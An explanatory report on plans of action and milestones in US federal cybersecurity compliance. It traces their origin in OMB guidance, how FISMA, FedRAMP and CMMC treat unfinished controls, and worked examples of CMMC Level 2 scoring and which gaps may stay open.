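# Plans of action and milestones: provisional credit for unfinished security controls

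## What a plan of action and milestones is

A plan of action and milestones (POA&M, or plan of action for short) records a security weakness that an organization has found but not fixed. It lists the fix, the office responsible for it, the resources needed, the interim steps and a completion date. US federal agencies have kept such plans since 2001. Companies that sell cloud services to those agencies and contractors that handle sensitive information for the Pentagon now keep them too.

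With a plan to add missing safeguards, an agency can run a system, a cloud company can sell a service, and a contractor can win a contract before all the required safeguards are in place. This permission can be called provisional credit. Developers of advanced AI systems have made similar promises about protecting their model weights, the files that hold a trained model.

### Basic terms

A control is a specific safeguard that a standard requires, such as multifactor login, visitor logs or a screen that locks when nobody is using it. Most of the controls in this report come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. In an assessment, somebody checks whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome", the test given in NIST's control catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems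 and Organizations* (SP 800-53). A finding is an assessor's conclusion that a control falls short. Federal budget officials call much the same thing a "weakness".

An authorization to operate is a senior official's decision to let a system run and to accept the remaining risk. Under SP 800-53, the official must be a federal employee and is accountable for that risk. The official bases this decision on a package whose main parts are the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports and the plan of action. The official therefore has a record of the known gaps and promised repairs when signing.

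### The fields, and one entry from finding to closure

The format goes back to the Government Information Security Reform Act of 2000, which required agencies to assess their own security every year and to undergo independent assessments. Nextgov's *Further security guidance given* (2001) described the act as combining existing federal security mandates. In June 2001 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency budgets and security policy, asked agencies for a plan, with milestones, to correct any weaknesses the assessments found, as well as the results themselves (OMB 2001). Several agencies asked what such a plan should look like.

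OMB's director, Mitchell Daniels, answered on October 17 with memorandum M-02-01, *Guidance for Preparing and Submitting Security Plans of Action and Milestones* (Daniels, 2001). It defined the plan as "a tool that identifies tasks that need to be accomplished" and attached an eight-column spreadsheet. Agencies had two weeks to complete a plan for every program and system with a known weakness, though they could ask for more time. The plans had to cover weaknesses no matter who had found them, and had to either include the results of outside audits or accompany the plans that did. NIST's glossary defines the term in nearly the same words and cites the memorandum.

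By 2004 the first column also included a severity grade. *FY 2004 Reporting Instructions for the Federal Information Security Management Act* (Bolten, 2004) listed three grades. A "significant deficiency" is serious enough that the agency head and outside agencies must know about it and correction must start immediately or almost immediately. A "reportable condition" is less serious but still needs the attention of internal management. Any other problem is an "other weakness".

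The table shows the eight columns with an invented entry that follows the 2004 instructions. In the example, an assessor visits an agency's benefits offices in March and finds that none of the workstations at the public counters lock when the clerk walks away.

| Column | What the agency enters | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weakness and severity | A brief description and one of the three grades | Other weakness. No automatic screen lock on counter workstations |
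| 2. Owner | The office that the agency head will hold responsible | Workstation support branch |
| 3. Resources | Estimated cost, source of the money, and obstacles other than money | $12,000 from existing funds. An old claims program loses unsaved work when the screen locks |
| 4. Scheduled completion date | The original date, which stays as written | June 30 |
| 5. Milestones | Interim steps, each with its original date | Repair claims program, April 29. Try the lock at one office, May 31. Install everywhere and test, June 30 |
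| 6. Changes to milestones | New dates for steps that have slipped | Repair, May 27. Trial, June 28. Install and test, July 29 |
| 7. Source | The review that found the weakness | Annual control assessment, March 10 |
| 8. Status | "Ongoing" or "completed", with the date of completion | Completed, July 28 |

The supplier of the claims program delivers its repair four weeks late. The support branch writes the new dates in column 6 and leaves columns 4 and 5 unchanged, so anyone who opens the plan in July can see both the original dates and the delay. The agency counts the entry among its delayed weaknesses in the quarterly summary due to OMB on June 15 and adds a brief explanation.

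Technicians switch on the lock at the last counter on July 20. The status stays "ongoing" for eight more days because Daniels reserved "completed" for a weakness that is fully resolved and whose fix has been tested. On July 28 a tester leaves a sample of machines idle and sees them lock, and the branch closes the entry. The entry stays in the plan until the weakness has been resolved for more than a year.

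The 2001 memorandum that introduced the rule against rewriting dates misnumbered the form's columns. Its list of fields that could not be changed included the one meant for changes, and it referred to a ninth column that the form did not have. Bolten's version corrected this by requiring the weakness, completion date, milestones and source to stay as first written.

A collection of these plans also shows where an agency's security is weak. Daniels therefore asked agencies to use general phrases such as "inadequate password controls", collected the spreadsheets on diskette and promised to keep the combined files on a stand-alone computer. Because OMB had tied the plans to the budget process, it also treated parts of them as confidential budget advice. Under the 2004 instructions, an agency could give Congress the columns for weakness, milestones, changes, source and status on request, but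 the instructions did not list those for owner, resources and scheduled completion date.

The format could cover even a system running without written management authorization, as one of the memorandum's sample entries shows. The planned fix is to obtain that authorization by the end of December. Bolten's version of the sample rated the weakness a significant deficiency and put the cost of the work at $25,000.

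### The duty in law and in NIST's standards

Congress replaced the 2000 act with the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, and OMB carried the plans over to the new law in its 2003 guidance. A 2014 act, also abbreviated FISMA, superseded most of the 2002 text, according to *Federal Information Security* (2019) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The current requirement is in section 3554 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code, *Federal agency responsibilities*. Paragraph (b)(6) requires each agency's security program to include a process for "planning, implementing, evaluating, and documenting remedial action" on any deficiencies. The paragraph doesn't mention a plan of action, columns or deadlines, which OMB added.

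NIST made the plan a control in its own right, CA-5 in SP 800-53. The control requires an organization to develop a plan of action that documents how it will correct the weaknesses noted in an assessment and reduce or eliminate known vulnerabilities. The organization must then update the plan, at intervals it sets, using new assessments, audits and monitoring. CA-5 alone requires only that the plan be kept accurate, so an agency could satisfy its wording with a current plan even if every repair were late. The obligation to do the work comes from the word "implementing" in the statute.

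For contractors and other organizations outside government, NIST publishes a shorter standard, SP 800-171. Requirement 3.12.2 in its second revision, which CSF Tools' *03.12.02* reproduces, is stronger than CA-5 because it requires organizations to "develop and implement" plans of action that correct deficiencies. The third revision, like CA-5, requires them only to develop and update the plans. The Pentagon was still assessing contractors against the second revision in November 2025.

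### The three regimes

FISMA covers federal agencies and the contractors that run systems for them. Assessors test each system's controls, and the authorizing official decides how independent they must be from the system's owners. A good result supports an authorization to operate. Each agency's inspector general, its independent internal auditor, separately evaluates the whole security program every year and tests a representative subset of systems.

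FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, applies much of the same catalogue to commercial cloud services. An independent firm normally assesses the provider, and if the provider passes, federal agencies can use the service without each repeating the whole assessment. FedRAMP's version of CA-5, reproduced in Cloudaware's *CA-5 Plan of Action and Milestones*, requires the provider to update and submit its plan of action at least monthly, compared with OMB's quarterly cycle.

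The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program covers defense contractors and their subcontractors. The rule that set up the program sorts them by the information they handle (Department of Defense, 2024). A firm that holds only basic contract information assesses itself every year against 15 requirements and must meet all of them. A firm that holds more sensitive unclassified information is assessed every three years against the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. Depending on the contract, it assesses itself or hires an accredited outside assessor. The department expected about 8,350 medium and large firms to need an outside assessor. Government assessors handle a third level, which adds 24 requirements.

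A firm that passes the assessment is eligible for a contract award. A firm that scores at least 80 percent can also win the contract, under a conditional status, if its remaining gaps are all on a list of permitted ones. A second assessment, called the closeout assessment, must confirm within 180 days that those gaps are closed. The department, now called the Department of War, set November 10, 2025 as the date to start putting these requirements into contracts, according to its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

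### What a plan of action is not

A plan of action is different from a system security plan, though people often confuse them, partly because the names are alike. A system security plan covers every requirement and describes how the organization meets it or intends to. At the benefits offices, the security plan included a line stating that workstations lock after fifteen minutes. The missing lock entered the plan of action only after the assessor's visit showed that line to be false. A defense contractor with a few missing controls may be able to list them in a plan of action, but without an up-to-date system security plan it gets no score.

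Now suppose the agency gives up on the screen lock and instead installs badge readers that log the clerk out whenever the badge leaves the counter. The readers are a compensating control, meaning a different safeguard, already working, that gives protection comparable to the required one. If the authorizing official accepts them as equivalent, the entry can close. If the agency instead posts a guard at the counter until the lock arrives, the entry stays open. The guard is mitigation, which reduces the risk from a weakness, while remediation removes the weakness.

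Suppose instead that the supplier of the claims program goes out of business, no repair is coming, and the official decides to leave the counters as they are. The weakness has now become a matter of risk acceptance, a formal decision to live with it. Nobody owes any further work and there is no completion date to miss. The boundary is easy to blur, because an official who authorizes a system with open entries in its plan is also accepting risk, at least for the time being. What separates the two cases is whether a repair is still due. (FedRAMP has a category of its own for vulnerabilities that a provider accepts.)

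The last confusion, which is peculiar to CMMC, is between two kinds of plan. The same fault can fall under either, depending on whether an assessor has recorded it. Suppose a defense contractor's workstations all lock correctly during an assessment, but a software update turns the lock off some months later. The Department of War's guidance lets the contractor record this in an "operational plan of action", which has no fixed deadline and is meant for patches, routine maintenance and temporary deficiencies that arise after a control was first in place. If the update instead turns the lock off shortly before an assessment, and the assessor scores the requirement "not met", the contractor needs a formal plan of action and falls under the 180-day limit.

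The terms are easy to confuse because SP 800-171 already used "plans of action" for a contractor's ordinary list of repairs. NIST's draft of the third revision headed the requirement "Plan of Action and Milestones". Epley (2023), of the University of Arizona, objected in *Comment Template for Initial Public Draft of NIST SP 800-171, Revision 3* that the Pentagon had advised organizations to avoid that term for their own lists because CMMC assessors use it. Epley suggested "List of Deficiencies" instead, but NIST kept its heading.

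## How a plan can stand in for a finished control

An assessor who finds a control missing records it as missing, even if a plan of action covers it. The plan matters when someone later decides whether an agency may run the system, a provider may sell the service or a firm may win the contract. The Pentagon once let a plan count as implementing the security standard. The first version of CMMC then allowed no plans, and the second allows some.

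### Score and status

CMMC gives a contractor a score and a status. A firm that handles sensitive unclassified information scores 110 if it meets all 110 requirements. It loses points for each requirement that the assessor marks "not met", even if the firm has written a plan to meet it later, and more important requirements carry larger deductions.

Suppose a firm has five gaps, each worth one point and each of a kind that the rule permits on a plan. Writing the plan leaves its score at 105 but gives the firm a conditional status, without which it could not win the contract. Its score rises to 110 only when it has fixed the gaps and the closeout assessment confirms the repairs. The final status expires three years after the date of the conditional one, so the months spent on repairs count toward the three years.

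A second firm also scores 105, but it lost all five points on one important control that the rule bars from plans, so it has a score but no status. A contractor in this position who enters a self-assessment in the Supplier Performance Risk System, the Pentagon's database of supplier records, gets the message "No CMMC Status". According to the U.S. Department of War, this means that either the score is below 80 percent of the maximum or the plan contains a barred requirement. The message matters because contracting officers must check the database before an award. Under the Department of Defense's 2025 amendment to the *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement*, the Pentagon's contracting rules, a conditional status is enough.

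Assessors rarely give points for partial work. A requirement usually has several parts, and failing one part makes the whole requirement "not met". The scoring rule makes an exception for two important controls. A firm loses three points instead of five if its multifactor login covers only remote and privileged users, or if it encrypts data with a product that lacks federal validation. The Department of Defense's 2024 program rule also treats a control as unmet if it depends on a cloud service that is still going through FedRAMP. Under certain conditions, the assessor may re-evaluate a failed requirement during the assessment and for ten business days after it. A firm can regain the lost points by installing the missing safeguard in that time, but not by promising to install it in three months.

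FISMA sets no passing score. At the benefits offices in the earlier example, the authorizing official sees the missing screen lock in the plan of action, along with the cost of the fix, who is responsible for it and the June 30 completion date. The official weighs the chance that someone will misuse an unattended workstation against the harm of closing the counters, and may sign the authorization. Another official could refuse on the same facts. Here the plan is evidence of how long the risk will last, and a believable completion date makes the weakness easier to accept.

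Under FedRAMP, a cloud service can hold a certification while its plan lists open findings, and the agencies that use the service can read the plan and follow the monthly updates. An agency with more sensitive data can decide that a finding matters more to it than to other agencies.

Under CMMC, the Department of Defense gives contracting officers a firm's status, total score and affirmation of compliance, but not its results on individual requirements. It also refused to let prime contractors look up the scores of possible subcontractors. Outside assessors record failed requirements in a separate database, which is open to assessors and the program office. Contracting officers therefore cannot weigh a firm's particular gaps, so the rule has to specify in advance which ones are acceptable.

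### When a plan counted as implementation

The Pentagon's earlier rule required contractors to implement NIST SP 800-171 as soon as practical and no later than December 31, 2017. Submitting an offer counted as a firm's representation that it would do so, and the firm did not have to prove that it had.

In September 2017 Shay Assad, who directed the Pentagon's procurement policy, sent guidance to its contracting staff. According to the guidance, which the law firm Wiley quoted in *As Deadline for Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance Looms DOD Acknowledges Industry Gaps*, a company should document implementation by the deadline with a system security plan and plans of action for whatever was still missing. Pillsbury's *Cybersecurity DFARS Reinterpreted* cited the guidance as proof that the two documents could fulfill the standard's requirements. Inside Government Contracts, a legal blog, reported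 that the department interpreted "implementation" as having both documents. Wiley's article more cautiously called this a way to comply "at least in theory".

On this reading, a contractor complied if it had 70 of the 110 controls in place at the deadline and listed the other 40 in a plan. Arnold & Porter's *DoD Ushers in CMMC and NIST Assessment Methodology* (2020) described the regime as "in some respects" a documentation exercise. The department expected contractors to carry out their plans and eventually implement every control, but it set no firm timing and did not have to check. SP 800-171 at the time recommended plans of action for "individual, isolated, or temporary deficiencies", a description that fits 40 missing controls poorly.

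Buying offices could ask for more. Inside Government Contracts (2017) noted that the guidance gave examples of how these offices could use the plans when choosing a contractor. They could also make the security plan part of the contract, as Jackson Kelly's *DoD Issues New Guidance for Selected Portions of DFARS 252.204-7012* explained, or add terms for monitoring the work. Without such terms, nobody in government had a duty to track the fixes. General Dynamics Electric Boat, a submarine builder, hosted slides on the rule that told suppliers they didn't need a separate body to certify their compliance.

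In 2019 the Department of Defense's inspector general found that contractors "did not consistently implement" the required safeguards, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The department responded in two ways through a single interim rule, the *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020).

The first response, from November 30, 2020, required a contractor covered by SP 800-171 to have a current assessment on record before an award, with a score that reflected the requirements it had not yet implemented. The score distinguished a contractor with 40 controls still on its plan from one that had finished. But the rule set no minimum, so a low score did not bar a contractor from the award. The second response was CMMC.

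### From no plans to some plans

CMMC 1.0 replaced contractors' self-attestation with an outside assessment. Its Level 3, the nearest equivalent to today's Level 2, covered all 110 requirements of SP 800-171, 20 further practices and 3 management processes. Contractors had to comply fully before the award, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Say Hello to 2.0* (2021) pointed out, so a plan to comply later was not enough.

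In the interim rule, the Department of Defense chose to require certification when a contract is awarded. It had also considered requiring it when a firm made its offer, or some time after the award. Requiring it at the offer would have left contractors too little time to prepare. Waiting until after the award would have put the risk on the department, because a contractor might not reach the required level "in a reasonable amount of time". Such a delay would affect the whole supply chain, because the contractor could not properly pass sensitive information to its suppliers. The department asked for comments on its choice, including the effect on small businesses.

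In March 2021 the Department of Defense began an internal review, informed by more than 850 public comments on the interim rule (its 2024 account puts the number at about 750). That November it announced CMMC 2.0 in *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) 2.0 Updates and Way Forward* (2021). The new version dropped two of the five levels and the practices unique to CMMC. The department also promised a "time-bound and enforceable" process for plans of action. Wiley judged in its alert *Cyber Developments* (2021) that the department had "radically altered" the original concept.

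The department suspended its pilot work and stopped approving CMMC requirements in solicitations until it had finished the new rules. The ban on plans therefore never came into general use, and there is little evidence of how contractors would have behaved under it.

The 2021 notice gave only a general reason for the change: to streamline the program and improve its implementation. The Net Effect (2021), a blog, quoted a fuller statement of the Department of Defense's intent to set a baseline of requirements for contractors to meet before award and leave "a remaining subset" to a plan. The department's 2024 rule listed accountability "while minimizing barriers to compliance" among the goals of the revision. Within limits, a contractor could bid while still working toward full compliance.

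Those limits drew more than forty comments. Some commenters wanted one to three more years to finish repairs, or no deadline at all. Others wanted extensions through the contracting officer, a more generous first year, or plans that could include any requirement regardless of its weight. One suggested dropping controls that many firms fail. The Law360 article *How DOD Can Improve Flexibility Under Proposed Cyber Rule* proposed keeping the minimum score but deleting the list of barred requirements, so that more firms could qualify for contracts. The department's summary of the comments on plans lists no requests to return to the ban.

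The Department of Defense rejected calls for looser terms. It called the deadline and the choice of permitted gaps "a risk-based decision", reflecting how much risk it would accept and for how long. To those who complained that CMMC would force them to speed up repairs on existing plans, it replied that the requirement had been in place since 2017 and that it "did not intend nor expect" plans to stay open for years. When a respondent to the later contract rule asked for extra time for new bidders, the department declined and pointed to the plans of action that the program already allowed.

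### The argument for provisional credit

The reasons that the department and the commenters gave fit together into an argument with four premises:

1. No large system has every control finished.
2. An all-or-nothing test rewards organizations for hiding their gaps.
3. The gaps that remain are tolerable for a while.
4. The organization will close them.

If all four are true, an organization that admits a few gaps and plans how to fix them should be able to keep working in the meantime. But there are serious objections to all four.

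No large system has every control finished. Several commenters thought the 180-day limit would apply to ordinary patching and maintenance, which they said would make full compliance impossible. The Defense Cybersecurity Group's *Comments on DFARS Case 2019-D041* similarly objected that the affirmation of continuous compliance contractors must sign would have senior officials swear to something that "cannot be true".

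Operational plans of action already cover temporary failures, such as a patch that breaks a control for a week, but not controls that nobody ever installed. The Department of Defense also added "enduring exceptions" for special circumstances in which full compliance isn't feasible. Outside those cases, size alone is a weak excuse for unfinished controls. A contractor can reduce the work by keeping its sensitive information in a separate part of its network and finishing every control there.

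The premise still has some force because a contractor that fails one part of a requirement in an assessment fails the whole requirement. In the earlier example of a software update that turned off a screen lock, the contractor had a formal gap only if the fault was found in an assessment. A careful firm can be unlucky enough to have such a fault on the day it is assessed. The premise therefore supports credit for a few isolated gaps, but it gives little support for crediting a contractor that has 40 controls on its plan and had years to install them.

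**An all-or-nothing test rewards contractors for hiding gaps.** Under CMMC 1.0, a contractor that admitted one missing control would have lost the contract, while one that convinced the assessor the control was in place would have kept it. The temptation to hide gaps is greater when contractors assess themselves, as CMMC 2.0 lets many of them do. Provisional credit makes honesty less risky, at least for gaps that a plan can cover.

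The objection is that it moves the temptation elsewhere. A firm one point short of the minimum score, or one with a single barred gap, has as much to gain from a false answer as any firm had under CMMC 1.0. And the practice after 2017 shows what can happen when honesty is cheap and nothing follows from it. A contractor could list its gaps openly and leave them there. On this view, outside assessors and penalties for false statements are a better remedy for concealment than leniency. (A knowingly false affirmation can lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, a federal fraud law.)

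Outside assessors help, but they normally come only once every three years. The Department of Defense had proposed that contractors notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of any "lapses in information security", but it removed this duty from the final contract rule after respondents objected that the phrase was unclear and the reports duplicated others. It relied instead on the existing duty to report cyber incidents and on the annual affirmation. The government may therefore learn of a broken control that has not yet led to an incident only if somebody at the firm is willing to disclose it. The premise still rests on reasoning about incentives, because CMMC 1.0 never ran long enough to show how much contractors would have concealed. It seems plausible for firms that are nearly compliant, and weaker for those that would fail the threshold anyway.

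**The remaining gaps are tolerable for a while.** The department's scoring system is meant to weight each unmet requirement by its risk, and the rule keeps most of the heavily weighted ones off plans. CMMC's lowest level allows no plans at all, even though it covers the least sensitive information, so provisional credit is available only above a basic level of security.

Points are a crude measure of danger, though. An attacker needs only one way in, and several gaps worth few points each may be more dangerous together than their total suggests if they are in the same part of a network. The Department of Defense has also said that protecting one sensitive document takes the same requirements as protecting many, in reply to a small company that asked for relief because it handled few of them. If all 110 requirements are necessary for a single document, it is hard to see why a contractor may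 receive that document with some of them unmet.

The small company wanted a permanent exemption, while a plan covers a short period, and the department judged that it could bear the extra risk for that long. It made that judgment once, for all contractors. Three commenters asked for plans based on the risk in each case, which would be closer to FISMA, where an official can examine the actual system and its interim protections. A contractor could then explain why a gap that looks serious is harmless on its network. But thousands of contractors could make such arguments, and the contracting officer does not see the individual gaps. A fixed list is easier to apply but will sometimes misclassify a gap. Dropping the list, as the Law360 article proposed, would leave the total score as the only check on whether a gap is tolerable.

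**The organization will close the gaps.** The other three premises depend on this one. A gap that is tolerable for six months may not be tolerable for six years, and disclosing a weakness does not protect the customer if the firm never fixes it. Winning the contract may also remove the firm's main reason to finish. The department raised much the same concern in 2020, when it declined to let contractors earn their certification after the award. Under CMMC 2.0, it accepts part of that risk.

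CMMC 2.0 accepts less of the risk from unfinished controls than it might seem. A conditional status requires a minimum score and lapses unless a closeout assessment confirms the repairs in time. The plans of 2017 had neither condition. Federal agencies have kept plans of action since long before CMMC, and auditors have repeatedly examined how many of the promised repairs were made late or never. Their findings are the best available test of whether such promises are kept. When a repair is never made, the authorizing official or contracting department has accepted the risk permanently, without anyone having decided to do so.

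## Which gaps may be left open

CMMC uses fixed numbers and lists to determine which gaps a plan may cover, while FISMA leaves the decision to the authorizing official. FedRAMP used to refuse certification to any cloud service with open high-risk findings, but its 2026 rules for applicants do not include that condition.

### The CMMC conditions

The CMMC conditions differ by level and appear in section 170.21(a) of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements* reproduces.

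At Level 1 the rule permits no plan of action "at any time", so a firm that meets 14 of the 15 requirements fails.

At Level 2, which covers more sensitive information, a contractor with open gaps gets conditional status only if it meets three conditions. The conditions are the same whether it assesses itself or hires an outside assessor.

1. Its score divided by the number of requirements, 110, is at least 0.8. This works out to a score of 88.
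2. No requirement on the plan is worth more than one point, with one exception for encryption.
3. The plan includes none of six requirements that the rule lists by name.

eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, a separate section of the regulations, sets the point values. A requirement is worth five points if its absence "could lead to significant exploitation of the network" or to the theft of sensitive information. It is worth three if the effect would be "specific and confined", and one if the effect would be "limited or indirect". A count of the rule's lists gives 42 requirements worth five points, 14 worth three and 51 worth one. A contractor can lose three or five points on each of the two controls with partial credit, multifactor login and encryption. The system security plan has no point value.

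The second condition therefore excludes more than half of the standard's requirements from plans, including vulnerability scanning and the basic rule that only authorized users may have access. A contractor may postpone the automatic screen lock from the earlier examples because it is worth one point.

The exception for encryption covers only the three-point case, in which a contractor encrypts information with a product that lacks validation under the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS). A contractor that uses no encryption can't get the status. Multifactor login has no such exception, even when partly installed. Section 170.21 doesn't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that unvalidated encryption gives all the information some protection, while multifactor login limited to remote and privileged users leaves everyone else with only a password.

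Five of the six requirements on the named list are worth one point each, so a contractor could postpone them if the list didn't exist:

- controlling connections to outside systems
- controlling what information appears on public systems
- escorting visitors
- keeping logs of physical access
- managing keys, locks and other physical access devices

The sixth is the system security plan. Naming it makes little practical difference, since a contractor without one gets no score.

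The list probably includes its five one-point items because they also belong to the basic set that Level 1 firms must meet. That would explain why a contractor may postpone the screen lock but not the log of who entered the building. The rest of the basic set is worth three or five points at Level 2, so the condition on points already keeps it off plans. With the list added, a firm that holds more sensitive information can't postpone anything that a Level 1 firm has to finish.

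The scoring rule requires a plan for every unmet requirement, so a contractor can't get around these conditions by leaving out a gap that isn't allowed on a plan. In all, 46 one-point requirements may go on a plan, as may the encryption requirement if the contractor has some encryption in place, but the other 63 may not.

### Worked scores

The table applies the Level 2 conditions to five contractors. "Permitted" means the gap is worth one point and is not on the named list.

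| Open gaps | Points lost | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 permitted gaps | 22 | 88 | Conditional status |
| Unvalidated encryption and 19 permitted gaps | 3 + 19 = 22 | 88 | Conditional status |
| One five-point gap | 5 | 105 | No status |
| 23 permitted gaps | 23 | 87 | No status |
| No log of physical access | 1 | 109 | No status |

The contractor with 22 gaps scores exactly the minimum, since 88 divided by 110 is 0.8. It may postpone almost half of the 46 requirements that are eligible for postponement. One more gap would lower its score to 87, or 0.79, and it would receive no provisional credit.

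A contractor can lose at most 22 points, and unvalidated encryption takes three of them. That leaves room for 19 other one-point gaps, so this contractor reaches the same score with 20 open gaps instead of 22.

If the contractor with 105 points lacks only vulnerability scanning, it fails, like the earlier firm with the same score, because it can't put a five-point gap on a plan. The contractor with 109 points fails because the missing log is on the named list.

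Five small gaps count the same as one large gap in the score, but a firm can qualify for the status with 22 small gaps and cannot with one large gap. A firm with a higher score can therefore lose a contract to a firm with a lower one.

This is defensible if the point values are right. Without scanning, the contractor with 105 points may not notice a weakness that exposes its whole network, while each of the 22 gaps at the contractor with 88 points should have only a limited effect. But the first contractor may also be much closer to finishing, since it has one repair to make and the second has 22 to make within 180 days.

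### Gaps that cost no points

The scoring rule requires assessors to mark some unfinished or missing safeguards as met, so these don't enter this calculation. They include the "enduring exceptions" mentioned earlier, for equipment on which full compliance isn't feasible, if the contractor describes them in its system security plan. They also include temporary deficiencies that the contractor is already handling through an operational plan of action, but the assessor has to see that the contractor reviews them and is making progress.

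Controls that a contractor never installed don't qualify as temporary deficiencies. The definition in eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) also requires that a fix be available or in process. During a first installation, the term covers only specific problems with "a very limited subset of equipment".

Under this definition, two contractors that are both using encryption without current validation on the day of the assessment can receive different scores. One bought a validated product and then installed a security patch, and the patched version is not validated. The rule gives this as an example of what may be a temporary deficiency, in which case the contractor would lose no points. The other bought a product that was never validated and loses three points. The difference is that the first contractor had met the requirement and was keeping its software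 up to date.

Requirements that don't apply to a contractor also count as met. Suppose ten of the 110 don't apply because the contractor has no equipment of the relevant kind, and 22 permitted gaps are open. The contractor has met 78 of the 100 requirements that do apply, but it still scores 88 and qualifies. The threshold is therefore a little looser for firms with simple systems.

### Level 3

Level 3 adds 24 requirements for contractors on the Pentagon's most critical programs. *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*, a slide deck from the DoD CIO, describes them as aimed at advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled, well-funded attackers who persist over a long period. Each requirement is worth one point. The threshold is again 0.8, so a contractor must meet at least 20 requirements (0.8 × 24 = 19.2) and may leave up to four open.

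Seven of the 24 can't go on a plan:

- a security operations center
- a cyber incident response team
- a risk assessment informed by current threats
- a plan for supply chain risk
- a response to supply chain risk
- a written rationale for the chosen security solutions
- security for specialized assets, such as industrial equipment

All 24 requirements are each worth one point, so a limit on points per gap would not separate more important gaps from less important ones. Only the named list does that. A contractor that lacks only a security operations center scores 23 but cannot get the conditional status that a contractor with four permitted gaps gets with a score of 20.

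A contractor must also have the maximum Level 2 score before a Level 3 assessment can begin, so the four open gaps can only be among the requirements that Level 3 adds to the 110 in Level 2.

### FedRAMP before and after 2026

Before its 2026 rules, FedRAMP would not list a service as certified while the service had open High risks, according to its *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)*, which the program now keeps only for reference. Every risk from the initial assessment had to appear in the plan of action. The guidance set no limit on the number of Moderate and Low risks, but an agency's authorizing official reviewed the plan and could require the provider to fix or reduce some of them first, depending on how much risk the agency would tolerate.

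A provider could meet the cut-off without removing the weakness. If other safeguards made an attack less likely or less harmful, it could ask for a lower rating, and a High risk might become a Moderate one. If the independent assessor had not validated the change, the agency's official had to approve it before authorizing the service. FedRAMP's form for briefing agencies on these cases has columns for the initial rating, the current rating and the reasons for the change.

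Providers cannot fix some weaknesses, for example because the repair would break the system. FedRAMP would not approve an exception for such a weakness if it was rated High, and the provider had to reduce the risk by other means. Even an approved exception stayed in the plan as an open risk. CMMC is more lenient, since it counts an enduring exception as met and its scoring rule sets no severity limit.

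FedRAMP launched its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on June 24. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) called the change a "major overhaul". The application rules (FedRAMP, 2026) require a complete package of security information that the provider has checked within the past seven days. All but the lowest class of service also need a recent independent assessment, and a provider with an agency sponsor needs that agency's signed authorization. The application rules do not limit the number or severity of open findings, and the rules for FedRAMP's own conduct (FedRAMP, 2026) do not require it to reject a service with serious ones.

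Under the new rules, severity still matters, but mainly for how soon a vulnerability should be repaired. Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), the provider rates each vulnerability from N1 (minimal effect on agencies) to N5 (debilitating effect on more than one agency). The provider also judges whether an attacker is likely to be able to exploit the vulnerability, and whether malicious data from the internet can reach it. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) recommends how soon the provider should reduce the risk, based on these judgments. "Vulnerability" here includes even an out-of-date description of a control.

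A provider may also classify a vulnerability as accepted, which means the provider doesn't intend to fix it fully or won't do so within the maximum period (FedRAMP, 2026). The provider must explain its reasons in its reports to agencies, but the reporting rules don't limit the number or severity of the vulnerabilities it may accept.

The new rules also move some of the record-keeping to the agencies. FedRAMP's (2026) list of required controls for Class D, the most demanding class, omits CA-5, which had required providers to keep a plan of action. FedRAMP instead advises agencies to maintain their own plans based on the providers' reports, for instance when an agency keeps using a service whose accepted vulnerabilities put its systems at risk.

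The rules on rating and fixing vulnerabilities become mandatory for new applicants on December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027. FedRAMP had planned to make them mandatory in June 2027 but made the date earlier after a directive from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which oversees the security of civilian federal networks.

### The official's judgment under FISMA

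FISMA has no fixed limit on open gaps and no passing score. OMB's 2004 instructions even provided for plans that contain a "significant deficiency", the most serious grade of weakness.

The authorizing official also decides whether an agency may use a cloud service. FedRAMP's *CSP Authorization Playbook* explains that this official must accept the risk of using it. Under the old FedRAMP rules, the official chose among services with no open High risks. If FedRAMP no longer enforces this minimum, more depends on whether each agency reads the provider's reports and is prepared to refuse the service.

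### What each kind of limit prevents

A cap on the total prevents a contractor from postponing most of the work. The contractor with 40 controls on its plan, which could comply under the 2017 guidance, would now score 70 at best, well below the required 88. But a cap alone still allows serious gaps. A contractor could have four five-point gaps and two one-point gaps, still score 88, and win a contract without vulnerability scanning or proper limits on who can log in. The Law360 proposal to drop the list of barred requirements would have allowed this.

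With a severity cut-off, a contractor can't postpone those four controls, but it can postpone any number of smaller ones. If CMMC's only conditions were those on severity and named requirements, a contractor could leave all 46 permitted gaps open, use unvalidated encryption, and still qualify with a score of 61.

A cut-off also depends on who rates the gaps. The Pentagon fixed its ratings in a regulation, so a contractor can't argue a five-point gap down to one point. The same rating applies to every network, however well other safeguards protect it. FedRAMP providers rate vulnerabilities in the context of their own service, which should be more accurate, but they have a reason to rate them low. FedRAMP warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgments about whether a weakness is exploitable will affect a provider's certification, but it would have to discover them first, perhaps after an attack.

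A named list is useful where a general rating would lead to the wrong result. The Pentagon could bar the visitor escort requirement from plans without rating a missing escort as dangerous as a missing firewall. But a list covers only what its drafters thought of, and the Pentagon has to amend a regulation to change it.

CMMC's Level 2 combines all three limits, and each covers some of what the others miss. None of them addresses gaps that are minor individually but serious in combination. Suppose a contractor's workstations don't lock, its ordinary accounts can run some administrator functions, and its activity logs aren't protected against tampering. An employee who isn't allowed to see a certain file could sit down at a colleague's unattended computer, use an administrator function to open the file, and delete the record of doing so. Multifactor login doesn't help, because the colleague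 has already logged in. Each of these gaps is worth one point, so the contractor scores 107 and qualifies for a conditional status.

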